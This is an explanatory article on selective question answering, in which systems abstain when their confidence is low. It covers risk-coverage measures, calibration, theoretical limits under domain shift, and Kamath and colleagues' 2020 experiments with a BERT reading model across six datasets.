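# Selective question answering and abstention under domain shift

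## How a question-answering system decides whether to answer

In selective question answering, a system answers some questions and declines the rest. For each question, it produces an answer and a confidence score, a number that should be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. If the score reaches a threshold the developer set in advance, the user sees the answer. Otherwise the system abstains. It gives no definite answer, and may show a blank, pass the question to a person, or display a message such as "I don't know." This approach makes sense wherever a wrong answer does more harm than a missing one, as in medicine.

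A large language model (the kind of text-generating system behind chatbots) can abstain by writing that it does not know, without showing a score. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of work on these models, defines abstention as any refusal to provide an answer. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar difference in machine learning generally. In some designs a separate rule inspects the model's output, while in others a single model learns both to predict and to reject. In either case, developers build the rule from a particular collection of questions, and users then ask different ones. The remaining question is how many of these the system still answers, and how many of those answers are wrong.

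### Ten questions, worked through

Suppose a developer has built a system for questions about encyclopaedia articles. Users ask it ten questions, five about encyclopaedia articles and five about hospital leaflets. The table ranks the questions by confidence score. The last two columns of each row give the coverage and risk if the system answers that row's question and every question above it.

| Question | Topic | Score | Answer | Coverage | Risk |
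|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | encyclopaedia | 0.97 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | leaflet | 0.92 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | leaflet | 0.88 | right | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | leaflet | 0.81 | wrong | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | encyclopaedia | 0.77 | right | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | encyclopaedia | 0.74 | right | 60% | 17% |
| 7 | leaflet | 0.60 | wrong | 70% | 29% |
| 8 | encyclopaedia | 0.57 | right | 80% | 25% |
| 9 | encyclopaedia | 0.40 | wrong | 90% | 33% |
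| 10 | leaflet | 0.09 | wrong | 100% | 40% |

Coverage is the share of all questions that the system answers. Risk is the share of the answered questions that it gets wrong:

coverage = questions answered ÷ all questions

risk = questions answered wrongly ÷ questions answered

With the threshold at 0.70, the system answers six of the ten questions and gets one wrong, so coverage is 60% and risk is 1/6, or about 17%. Lowering the threshold to 0.50 adds two answers, one right and one wrong, which raises coverage to 80% and risk to 25%. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, named this the risk-coverage trade-off. Plotting risk against coverage as the threshold changes gives the risk-coverage curve. Risk usually rises with coverage, but with so few questions the curve jumps with each wrong answer and falls with each right one.

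Researchers summarize the curve in two ways. One is the area under it, where smaller is better. For the ten questions, the area is roughly the average of the risk column, 0.19. The other is coverage at a target accuracy, the largest share of questions that the system can answer while keeping, say, 80% of its answers correct. Here that share is 60%, because six answers include five right ones (83%) and every longer list falls below 80%. For a target of 90%, it drops to 30% because the error on question 4 has such a high score. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe the developer's aim as finding the rule that answers the most questions while keeping the risk below the target.

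Even a score that ranked the answers perfectly could not raise coverage to 100% at the 80% accuracy target in this example, because only six of the system's ten answers are right. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) gives the upper limit. If a system would get a share *a* of all questions right, a perfect ranking yields 100% accuracy up to coverage *a*, and accuracy *a*/*c* at any larger coverage *c*. With *a* = 0.6, accuracy falls to 80% at coverage 0.75, so the system could answer at most seven of the ten questions and still meet the target. The area under the ideal curve, plotted as error against coverage, is about 0.11. A system can have a poor curve because too many of its answers are wrong or because its scores rank them badly, and the gap between its curve and the ideal one measures only the ranking problem.

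Abstention recall is the number of questions a system correctly declines divided by the number it should decline. If the system should abstain whenever its answer would be wrong, the threshold of 0.70 leads it to decline questions 7, 9 and 10 but answer question 4, so its recall is 75%. Over-abstention means declining questions the system would have answered correctly, such as question 8. A system that declined every question would have perfect abstention recall, so recall means little without a measure of over-abstention.

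The right threshold for answering depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, which can change from one minute to the next. IBM's Watson, the computer that played the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*, raised its threshold when it was ahead and lowered it when it was behind, according to the Computing Community Consortium, an American computing-research body.

### Where the score comes from

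A system can get a confidence score with almost no extra computation by using a number the model has already produced. A neural network that chooses among candidate answers usually ends in a softmax, a function that turns the network's raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to one. MaxProb uses the largest of these numbers, the probability the model gives its top answer, as the confidence score. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* as a simple baseline for more elaborate methods to beat.

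A calibrator is a second model, usually a small one, trained to predict whether the first model's answer is correct. Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022), in *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*, describe training a calibrator by running the first model on questions it did not see in training, marking each answer right or wrong, and using those marks as training labels. The confidence score is the probability the calibrator assigns to the answer being right. The calibrator's inputs can include MaxProb and facts about the question, such as its length.

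A probe is a calibrator that uses a language model's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing a question. It may pick up information about likely errors that is missing from the output probabilities. A probe requires access to these activations, which a customer who can only send questions and receive text does not have.

### Ranking and calibration

A score can be good in two senses that are easily confused. The first is ranking ability, which is how well the score puts right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is ROC-AUC, which Hendrycks and Gimpel explain as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. The ten questions contain 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, and the score orders 20 of them correctly, so its ROC-AUC is 0.83.

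Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right. Of all the answers with a score of 0.7, seven in ten should be correct, and likewise at every other value. Formally, Rabanser and Papernot call a score *s* perfectly calibrated if

P(answer is right | *s* = *t*) = *t* for every *t* between 0 and 1.

If all ten questions instead get the same score, 0.6, and six of the ten answers are right, the score is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the system choose which questions to answer. The system answers every question if the threshold is 0.6 or lower and none if it is higher. ROC-AUC is 0.5, and coverage at 80% accuracy is zero. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) illustrates the same point with two imaginary systems that both get 40% of questions right when they answer all of them. The system with perfect confidence estimation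 reaches 80% accuracy when it answers only the half of the questions on which it is most confident, while the system whose confidence carries no information stays at 40% however few it answers.

Scores can also be badly calibrated and still rank answers well. If every score in the table is halved, the scores no longer match how often the answers are correct, but a threshold of 0.35 selects the same six questions that 0.70 selected before. Rabanser and Papernot show that this holds for any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores. Such a rescaling can repair calibration, but at a given coverage the system accepts the same answers. Hendrycks and Gimpel found a similar pattern in a real network that reads handwritten digits. Its top probability averaged 86% on the digits it misread, which is far too high as a measure of confidence, yet the same probability separated correct readings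 from errors with a ROC-AUC of 0.97.

Ranking matters most for selective answering, but calibration also matters when the questions come from more than one source. If a confidence score is too high on one group of questions and too low on another, it ranks the groups wrongly relative to each other, even if it ranks the questions within each group well.

### When the questions change

Domain shift occurs when test questions differ in kind from those used to build the system. For older reading models, which find an answer inside a passage supplied with the question, a different domain means a dataset with different passages and a different style of question from the dataset the model was trained on. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) adopt this convention in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, the first study of the problem in language processing.

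The convention fits badly with a language model trained on much of the web, since hardly anyone can say which subjects its training text left out. Researchers can still identify the much smaller set of questions used to pick the abstention threshold, train the calibrator or probe, or teach the model when to write that it does not know. For these models, domain shift means questions unlike that set. The source domain is therefore the kind of question on which the answering model or its abstention rule was trained. Wen and colleagues leave to future research whether abstention can become a general ability that carries over from one task or domain to another.

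Deployed systems seldom face unfamiliar questions only. Users ask some questions of the expected sort and some of other sorts, and Kamath and colleagues build their test to match. They draw test questions from a mixture:

p_test = α · p_source + (1 − α) · q_unknown

Here p_source is the distribution of questions in the source domain, q_unknown is the distribution in a domain the developer never saw, and α is the share of test questions drawn from p_source. Their main experiments set α to one half. While building the abstention rule, the developer may also have known outside data, a small sample of questions from a third distribution, q_known, which covers another domain. Questions from q_unknown are called unknown outside data and appear only in the test.

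The ten questions above are such a mixture, with encyclopaedia questions as the source domain, leaflet questions as the unknown domain and α = ½. The score averages 0.69 on the encyclopaedia questions and 0.66 on the leaflet questions, but the share of right answers falls from 80% to 40%. Within each group every right answer outscores every wrong one, so ROC-AUC is 1 for each group and a test on either alone would reveal no ranking errors. In all four misordered pairs, a wrong answer about a leaflet outscores a right answer about an encyclopaedia article.

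Domain shift also causes a separate problem with the threshold. A developer who had only the five encyclopaedia questions and wanted 80% accuracy would set the threshold at 0.40, because the system can answer all five and get four right. On the mixture, the system would answer nine questions at that threshold and get three wrong, for an accuracy of 67%. Coverage at a target accuracy, computed on the mixed test, does not reveal this failure, because the evaluator chooses the best threshold for that test after seeing which answers were right.

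One response is to abstain on every unfamiliar input, which Hendrickx and colleagues call novelty rejection. They contrast it with ambiguity rejection, which targets inputs that resemble the training data but that the model still cannot answer correctly. A novelty filter can work independently of the answering model, so it is easy to add to an existing system. In the example, it would answer only the five encyclopaedia questions, for 50% coverage at 80% accuracy. It would reject two correct answers about leaflets, both with scores near 0.9, and still let through the error on question 9. A plain threshold does better, with 60% coverage at 83% accuracy.

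The reading models that Kamath and colleagues tested answered around 40% to 50% of questions correctly on most of the unfamiliar datasets, so a filter that rejected every question from those datasets would have discarded all the correct answers too. Their setting excludes questions whose answer isn't in the passage, on which any system should abstain even when the material is familiar.

### How the idea developed

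The reject option began with machines that read print. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, sought the lowest error rate at a given rejection rate for characters spoiled by poor printing or noise in the device. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the general relation between the two rates. Chow's rule, as *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) restates it, rejects an input when the probability of its most likely class falls below a threshold, which amounts to MaxProb with the true probabilities in place of the model's. Abstention entered question answering through shared tasks, in which many teams run their systems on the same questions. According to *A Simple Measure to Assess Non-response* (Peñas and Rodrigo, 2011), the American evaluation series TREC became the first to let systems leave questions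 blank in 2001, but a year later had them rank all their answers by confidence instead. In 2009 the European series CLEF let teams submit the answers they had withheld, so that assessors could grade the component that withheld them. IBM's engineers made such answer validation central to Watson because *Jeopardy!* deducts money for a wrong response; Ferrucci and colleagues estimated that competing with champions required answering roughly 70% of questions, with more than 80% of the answers right. In 2017 Geifman and El-Yaniv brought selective prediction to deep neural networks. Their image classifier, allowed five guesses per image, kept its error at 2% on almost 60% of test images, a guarantee that held with 99.9% probability provided that new images came from the same distribution as the old. By 2019 researchers in medicine and computational chemistry had begun to study abstention on unfamiliar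 patients and molecules, and a year later Kamath and colleagues studied the same problem in question answering.

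## What theory says about abstaining in an unfamiliar domain

Theory gives a simple rule for when a model should answer if its chance of being right is known. That chance is usually unknown in an unfamiliar domain, and most of the results below concern what a developer can still guarantee without knowing it.

### The best rule when the chance of being right is known

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *k* points. If *p* is the chance that the answer is right, the expected score for answering is

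*p* − *k*(1 − *p*) = (1 + *k*)*p* − *k*

If *p* is the probability that an answer is correct and *k* is the penalty for an error, the expected score for answering is *p* − *k*(1 − *p*), which is above zero exactly when *p* > *k*/(1 + *k*). The threshold is 1/2 for *k* = 1 and 9/10 for *k* = 9. A question with *p* = 0.8 has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points when *k* = 1 and 0.8 − 1.8 = −1 when *k* = 9, so the same system should answer it under the first penalty and decline it under the second. Because the total is a sum over questions, applying this threshold to each question also gives the highest expected total. This is Chow's rule with the threshold calculated from the penalty for an error.

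If we treat the scores of the ten questions from the introduction as probabilities, then at *k* = 1 the system answers eight questions and gets six right, for 4 points; answering all ten would give 2. At *k* = 9 it answers the top two and gets 2 points, while answering all ten would give 6 − 36 = −30.

A penalty of 9 for each wrong answer can rule out questions that a 90% accuracy target would allow. Suppose a system has chances of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.85 of answering three questions correctly. If it answers all three, its expected accuracy is 93%, which meets the target. Under the penalty, the system should decline the third question, because the expected score for answering it is 0.85 − (9 × 0.15) = −0.5.

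The rule assumes that every answer is either right or wrong and that all errors are equally harmful, but free-form answers can be partly right, and a wrong drug dose does more harm than a wrong date. Under domain shift, though, the main problem is that *p* can be inaccurate. Suppose a system assigns 0.95 to a group of unfamiliar questions and gets 60% of them right. At *k* = 1 it still gains an average of 0.2 points per answer, so the overconfidence does no harm, but at *k* = 9 it loses an average of 3 points per answer.

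### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models set *k* to zero, so a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know." The threshold is then also zero, and the best policy is to answer everything. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes this incentive central to its explanation of why chatbots confidently state falsehoods. *Nature* published a revised version in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

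The formal result assumes that the grader gives 1 to a right answer and 0 to everything else, that the test-taker knows this, and that the list of possible answers is finite and contains at least one right answer. The probabilities that each answer is right therefore sum to at least 1, so at least one answer has a probability above zero. Giving that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining, which always scores 0. The proof doesn't depend on the domain, so it also covers unfamiliar questions, where guesses are more often wrong. The assumption that a right answer exists can fail for free-form questions. If a question rests on a false premise, there may be no right answer, and guessing then scores 0, the same as abstaining.

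The link between this result and the behaviour of real models is empirical. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose data, training methods and finished models by benchmark scores, which favours models that guess. They compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined the rest, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but with *k* = 1 it scores −56.2 points per hundred questions, compared with −4.8 for GPT-5-mini. Both would have scored higher by declining every question. When the prompt told both models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini also had the higher accuracy, 21.8% to 20.2%.

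Their remedy is to state the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess when guessing is free and abstain when it is costly. They suggest penalties of 1, 3 and 9, for thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. (The 2025 preprint prints 2 for the middle penalty, although its own formula gives 3.)

How strong the incentive to guess is depends on the test. A blind guess earns a quarter of a point on average on a four-option question, but only 1/365 of a point when the question is a stranger's birthday. For this reason, *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds the argument stronger for multiple choice than for open questions. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name two causes of hallucination, missing knowledge and the reward for guessing, but did no experiment to separate them. Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would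 kill ChatGPT tomorrow* accepts the mathematics but objects on commercial grounds, because it expects the solution to spoil ChatGPT for its users.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the argument altogether. They argue that a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, can only produce plausible continuations of text and cannot withhold an answer. Its probabilities, they say, reflect how common a phrase was in the training text and carry no information about truth. As evidence they cite their "Licensing Oracle," an outside program that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and forces the model to abstain when the check fails. They report that it prevented every false answer.

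That experiment shows that checking facts works when the facts are on record. It doesn't rule out that a model's own confidence is also informative, and other evidence suggests that it is. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) sorted the answers of Google's Gemma 3 27B into 14 bins by confidence and found that error rates fell almost linearly as confidence rose (a correlation of −0.97). Confidence also predicted when the model would abstain. Abstaining requires no special mechanism, since a model can generate "I don't know" like any other text. Kalai and colleagues don't attribute all errors to grading. Much of their paper proves that training on error-free text still produces errors about facts with no pattern to learn. For example, if a fifth of birthdays appear only once in the training text, a model fresh from that training should get at least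 about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Ackermann and Emanuilov's concern is still relevant to unfamiliar domains, because if a model's probabilities partly reflect how common a phrase is, they may be most misleading where there was little training text.

The remedy faces a more damaging objection. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a stated threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by only 0.8 percentage points. The four much larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the threshold rose, but all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. Both results show that stating the right rule doesn't give a model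 the probability it needs to apply that rule, though neither refutes the claim that grading shapes models in training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes earlier difficulties in training one model to follow any threshold a user might state.

### Why no rule fixed in advance is safe everywhere

A developer can apply the threshold outside the model instead of letting the model decide whether to abstain. Moon did this by asking each model whether its own answer was correct, using the result as a score, and calibrating the threshold on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. On PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects, this threshold did worse than the plain "I abstain" line did at a threshold of 0.75.

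A better confidence score might have worked better in the new domain, but no score could be guaranteed to work there. To see why, suppose a system answers patients' questions from memory at two hospitals with different rules.

| Question | Score | System's answer | Right at Hospital A | Right at Hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many hours before surgery must I stop eating? | 0.91 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
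| How many visitors may I have at once? | 0.84 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| After how many days do the stitches come out? | 0.77 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| How many nights will I stay? | 0.52 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

With the threshold at 0.70, the system answers three of the four questions at each hospital, for a coverage of 75%. Risk is 0% at Hospital A and 100% at Hospital B.

Changing the model or the abstention rule doesn't help. Patients at both hospitals ask the same questions in the same words, so any system treats them alike, whether its rule uses the score, the text or the model's internal activations. No answer is right at both hospitals, so the system's accuracies at A and B add up to at most 100%, and its risk is at least 50% at one of them. Among ten hospitals that all disagree, the worst risk is at least 90%. Only a system that always abstains avoids these bounds. More data from the source domain would not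 help, and neither would questions collected from the hospitals without answers, since the questions would be the same at each hospital.

The construction fails if the question names the hospital or comes with the hospital's leaflet. It therefore applies less to older reading models, which are given a passage that usually settles the answer, although two datasets can still have different accepted answers to the same question. It applies fairly well to language models that answer from memory, because laws, prices and office-holders differ by place and year, and users often leave out both. The construction is also a worst case. Real domains have much in common, and a threshold may work well in a new one, but the source data alone cannot guarantee this. Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee for images has the same limit. Conformal methods use held-out questions to set a threshold with a guaranteed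 error rate. They normally require the held-out and new questions to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and a change of domain breaks this condition.

### What a developer gains by assuming more

One natural assumption is that each question has the same right answer everywhere. This rules out the case of the two hospitals, but a further assumption must connect the familiar questions to the unfamiliar ones. Without it, two possible sets of right answers can agree on every encyclopaedia question and disagree on every leaflet question, and a developer with only encyclopaedia data cannot tell which set is correct.

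Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, connect the training and test domains by assuming that the correct labels in both follow the same rule from a limited class. Their abstract mentions the simplest such class, intervals on a line. Suppose a system must decide whether a number lies inside an unknown interval, and the training data show that 3 and 6 are inside while 1 and 9 are outside. Every interval that fits these data contains 4 and excludes 20, so the system can safely answer both, even though 20 is far from anything in training. Some of these intervals contain 7 and others do not, so it should abstain on 7. Under this assumption, the system should abstain when the rules that fit the training data disagree about an input, not merely because the input is unfamiliar.

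When the class of possible classifiers is rich, those that fit the training data will disagree on nearly every new input, and a system that abstained at every disagreement would hardly ever answer. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore also use the unlabeled test inputs. Their algorithm first fits a classifier to the training data. It then looks for a second classifier that agrees with the first on the training inputs but disagrees with it on many test inputs, rejects the test inputs in dispute, and repeats the search until it finds no more such classifiers. Even if an adversary picks the test inputs, the algorithm has a low error rate on them and a low rejection rate on inputs from the source domain.

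This guarantee has two practical limits. Its error rate is the share of *all* test inputs that the system answers wrongly, whereas risk is the share of answered inputs that it gets wrong. A system that errs on 2% of all inputs but answers only 4% has a risk of 50%. The guarantee also restricts rejections only in the source domain, so a system that declines every question from the new domain can satisfy it.

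Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards Optimally Abstaining from Prediction with OOD Test Examples*, bound the loss when each of those rejections carries a fixed penalty. The loss is at most the usual bound for familiar data plus the penalty times the statistical distance between the two distributions, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. In Kamath and colleagues' half-and-half mixture, if the two domains share no questions, the distance between mixture and source is one half, so the extra term equals the loss from abstaining on every unfamiliar question. The guarantee is then no better than what a perfect novelty filter would achieve.

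The assumption of a limited class is the hardest to justify for free-form question answering. The VC dimension measures the size of the class as the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. For intervals this is 2. For a large neural network it is so high that the bounds would require more labelled questions than anyone has. The algorithm also relies on finding the best-fitting rule in the class, which nobody can guarantee for such a network, and its basic version handles yes-or-no labels, not sentences with many correct wordings. Unlabelled questions are easy to get, at least for a company that already has users.

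Covariate shift is a different assumption, under which the mix of questions changes but the chance that a given answer to a given question is right does not. A developer who knew that chance for every question could use Chow's rule unchanged in the new domain. But a confidence score groups together questions with different chances of being answered correctly. Suppose that among the answers with a score of 0.85, those about dates are right 95% of the time and those about doses 45% of the time. In the source domain, 80% of these answers concern dates, so 85% are right and the score is perfectly calibrated. In the new domain, the accuracy for each type is the same, but only 20% of the answers concern dates, so 55% are right. At *k* = 3, where the threshold is 0.75, the system should answer these questions in the source domain, but doing so in the new domain loses an average of 0.8 points per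 question.

Unlabelled questions from the new domain can correct this. The developer weights each source question by how common its kind is in the new domain relative to the source, here 1/4 for dates and 4 for doses, and the weighted source data then give the correct 55%. The method fails when the new domain contains a kind of question that the source lacks, because there are no examples to weight.

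Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, use another ratio. They ask how much more common an input's features are among the model's right answers than among its wrong ones. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, a threshold on this ratio accepts the most right answers for any given share of wrong answers let through. Bayes' rule connects it to the penalty. If a share *a* of all the system's answers is right, it should answer when

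ratio > *k*(1 − *a*)/*a*

For *k* = 1, the ratio must exceed 0.25 when *a* = 0.8, as on the encyclopaedia questions, and 1.5 when *a* = 0.4, as on the leaflets. So the threshold has to rise sixfold even if only the proportions of right and wrong answers have changed.

The lemma holds for the true frequencies in the domain where the system is used. Heng and Soh estimate these frequencies from training data, so the lemma does not guarantee their experimental finding that such scores beat earlier ones under covariate shift. They also work with classifiers that choose from a fixed list of labels, which a system that writes free text does not have. When the right answer depends on an unstated place or date, the covariate shift assumption fails.

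### Where the gap to a perfect selector comes from

These results leave open which part of a system to blame when it selects badly. Rabanser and Papernot start from the ideal selector described in the introduction, which accepts every right answer before any wrong one. At a given coverage, the gap is the ideal accuracy minus the actual accuracy. For the ten questions at 60% coverage it is 100% − 83%, or 17 percentage points. They prove an upper bound on the gap with five terms, which Rabanser's thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), lists:

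gap ≤ Bayes noise + approximation error + ranking error + statistical noise + implementation or shift-induced slack

Bayes noise is the uncertainty that remains even when the input is used perfectly. The bound includes it because the ideal selector ranks answers by whether they turned out to be correct, which no real score can predict. Approximation error arises when the model is worse than the best possible predictor, and ranking error arises when the score places less reliable answers ahead of more reliable ones. Statistical noise comes from evaluating the system on a limited sample. The last term covers everything else, including the effect of domain shift.

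In the ten questions, shift shows up as ranking error, despite the name of that last term, because the score misorders answers only across the two groups. Subtracting 0.3 from every leaflet score would remove the gap and raise coverage at 80% accuracy from 60% to 70%. No order-preserving rescaling of all the scores could do this. The fix requires a way to tell leaflets from encyclopaedia articles and some evidence that leaflet scores are too high.

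The bound is more useful for diagnosis than for prediction because data from the source domain are not enough to estimate the shift term. Rabanser's experiments isolated the terms on synthetic data and image benchmarks, where each input has one label. For free-form answers, correctness also depends on the person or program grading them, so a change of grader can change the gap even when the system stays the same.

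### When abstaining lowers accuracy on a weak group

Even a rule that improves accuracy overall can make it worse for some users. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found that abstaining can widen the difference in accuracy between groups, and that on some groups accuracy falls as the system abstains more. They explain this through the margin, which is the system's confidence, rescaled to start at zero, with a plus sign if the answer is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. With the threshold at *τ*, the system answers when the margin *M* is at least *τ* or at most −*τ*, and its accuracy is

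P(*M* ≥ *τ*) / [P(*M* ≥ *τ*) + P(*M* ≤ −*τ*)]

Suppose each group's margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the system answers every question, it gets 84% right on a strong group with a mean of 1 and 40% right on a weak group with a mean of −0.25. Raising the threshold from 0 to 1 lifts accuracy on the strong group to 96% but lowers it on the weak group to 32%. If the groups are equally large, overall accuracy still rises from 62% to 71%. Accuracy falls on the weak group because, for a bell curve with mean *μ* and a standard deviation of 1, the odds that an answer with confidence *m* is right are e^(2*μm*) to 1. When *μ* is negative, these odds fall as confidence rises, so a higher threshold keeps the answers that are most likely to be wrong.

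The theorem covers symmetric margin distributions that are left-log-concave, which roughly means that the lower tail thins out at least as fast as an exponential curve, as a bell curve's does. For these distributions, abstaining steadily raises accuracy on a group if the system gets more than half of that group's questions right at full coverage, and steadily lowers it if the system gets fewer than half right.

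Accuracy below one half does not by itself mean that abstention will do harm; the theorem's conditions on the margins must also hold. The example system gets only 40% of the leaflet questions right, yet a threshold of 0.70 raises its accuracy on them to 67%, because its score ranks every correct answer in that group above every wrong one. Nothing in free-form question answering guarantees symmetric margins, and a developer cannot check them without graded answers from the group in question. Still, on most unfamiliar datasets, Kamath and colleagues' reading models had accuracy close to or below the point where, under the theorem, abstention starts to do harm.

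Jones and colleagues found that abstention can work well for models that are about equally accurate on every group when they answer every question. Training such a model usually requires labelled examples from each group, and there are none from an unknown domain.

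## The first controlled test, with one reading model and six datasets

The theory shows how one threshold can fail on a mixture of domains, but not how much a real system loses. Kamath and colleagues measured that loss in 2020 by holding a reading model fixed, varying the confidence score, and recording how many questions the system could answer at a given accuracy. Their model is tiny by current standards, but researchers still use their design, building the abstention rule on some datasets and testing it on others.

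### Six datasets in one format

The model was BERT-base, a neural network of about 110 million parameters that Google released in 2018. Kamath and colleagues used a version trained on SQuAD, a dataset that pairs each question with a Wikipedia paragraph. Each answer is a span, a run of consecutive words from that paragraph. The model gives every possible span a probability and returns the most probable one. MaxProb is the probability of that span.

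Five other datasets stood in for unfamiliar domains. All six came from a 2019 competition on reading unfamiliar material. *MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019) describes the competition, whose organizers converted 18 datasets to a single format in which every answer is a span of the passage and every passage is at most 800 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. A model trained on one dataset could therefore attempt the others without modification. The last column of the table shows how often the SQuAD-trained model's answer exactly matched an accepted one.

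| Dataset | Passages | Questions | Average passage length, in tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Wikipedia | from paid workers who saw the passage | 137 | 81% |
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | Google searches | 153 | 43% |
| HotpotQA | pairs of linked Wikipedia paragraphs | from paid workers, meant to require both paragraphs | 232 | 45% |
| NewsQA | CNN articles | from paid workers who saw only a headline and summary | 599 | 40% |
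| SearchQA | Google search snippets | *Jeopardy!* clues | 749 | 18% |
| TriviaQA | web pages found through Bing | trivia and quiz-league websites | 784 | 48% |

In each run, one of the five outside datasets served as known outside data and another as the unknown domain, which makes 5 × 4 = 20 pairings. The developer had 2,000 questions from the known dataset. The test contained 4,000 questions each from SQuAD and the unknown dataset. Unless noted otherwise, the results below are averages over the 20 pairings.

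The experiments kept only the HotpotQA questions that the dataset labels as hard. The known outside questions came from each dataset's training portion and the test questions from its validation portion, but in HotpotQA only the training portion includes easier questions. The model got 60% of the training portion right but 45% of the validation portion, so a calibrator trained on the first would have overestimated the model's accuracy on the second. In *Selective Prediction under Domain Shift for Question Answering*, a master's thesis on the same experiments, Kamath (2020) gives this mismatch as one reason for keeping only the hard questions.

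### The scores under comparison

The simplest rule applied MaxProb to the SQuAD-trained reading model. A developer with 2,000 outside questions could also add them to the reading model's training data and keep using MaxProb. Kamath and colleagues trained five such models, one for each outside dataset.

Their main proposal was to leave the model alone and spend the outside questions on a calibrator. They used a random forest, a collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the passage is longer than 300 tokens, and the forest averages the trees' verdicts on whether the answer is right. It had seven inputs:

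- the length of the passage
- the length of the predicted answer
- the model's five highest probabilities

The calibrator learned from 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 known outside questions, with another 400 of each for choosing its settings. The reading model had not trained on any of these questions. For comparison, a second calibrator used the same amount of data from SQuAD alone, with 3,200 questions for training and 800 for choosing settings. A small neural network and logistic regression did slightly worse as calibrators than the forest.

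The remaining scores use dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units of a network. Developers normally use it only in training. Kamath and colleagues left it on during the test and ran the model 30 times on each question, with different units off each time. One score was the answer's average probability over the 30 runs. Another was the negative of that probability's variance, so answers with steadier probabilities scored higher. They also built calibrators that took the averaged probabilities and the variance as inputs. Using dropout this way takes about 30 times as much computation per question and requires access to the model's internals.

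### How many questions each score let the system answer

| Score | Area under the curve | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 0.205 | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| MaxProb, with known outside data added to the model's training | 0.196 | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 0.193 | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and known outside data | 0.185 | 56.1% | 29.4% |
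| Dropout variance | 0.281 | 24.5% | 15.4% |
| Dropout average | 0.184 | 57.5% | 29.6% |
| Dropout average, with known outside data added to the model's training | 0.177 | 59.6% | 30.4% |
| Dropout calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 0.178 | 58.4% | 34.3% |
| Dropout calibrator trained on SQuAD and known outside data | 0.173 | 60.0% | 35.0% |
| Perfect selector for the SQuAD-trained model | 0.096 | 74.9% | 66.6% |

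Without dropout, the best calibrator raised coverage at 80% accuracy from MaxProb's 48.2% to 56.1%, or about 630 more answers in a test of 8,000 questions. The model got about 60% of the mixed questions right, so a perfect ranking would have reached 74.9% coverage. The calibrator therefore closed a little under a third of the gap between MaxProb and a perfect ranking at 80% accuracy, and less than a fifth of it at 90%.

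Known outside data accounts for only 2.4 points of the 7.8-point gain, although Kamath and colleagues stress its benefit. The other 5.4 points came from replacing MaxProb with a calibrator trained only on SQuAD questions, so a developer with no outside data could have gotten most of the improvement.

They also conclude that the outside questions are better used to train a calibrator than to retrain the model. The evidence for this is good when dropout isn't used. The calibrator led the retrained model by 4.3 points at 80% accuracy and by 6.7 at 90%, and it had the smaller area under the curve for every amount of known outside data they used. With dropout, the lead at 80% almost disappears (60.0% against 59.6%), though it is still 4.6 points at 90%. The dropout average, which needs neither a calibrator nor outside data, also slightly beat the best calibrator without dropout, so a developer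 who can run the model 30 times per question has less reason to train a calibrator.

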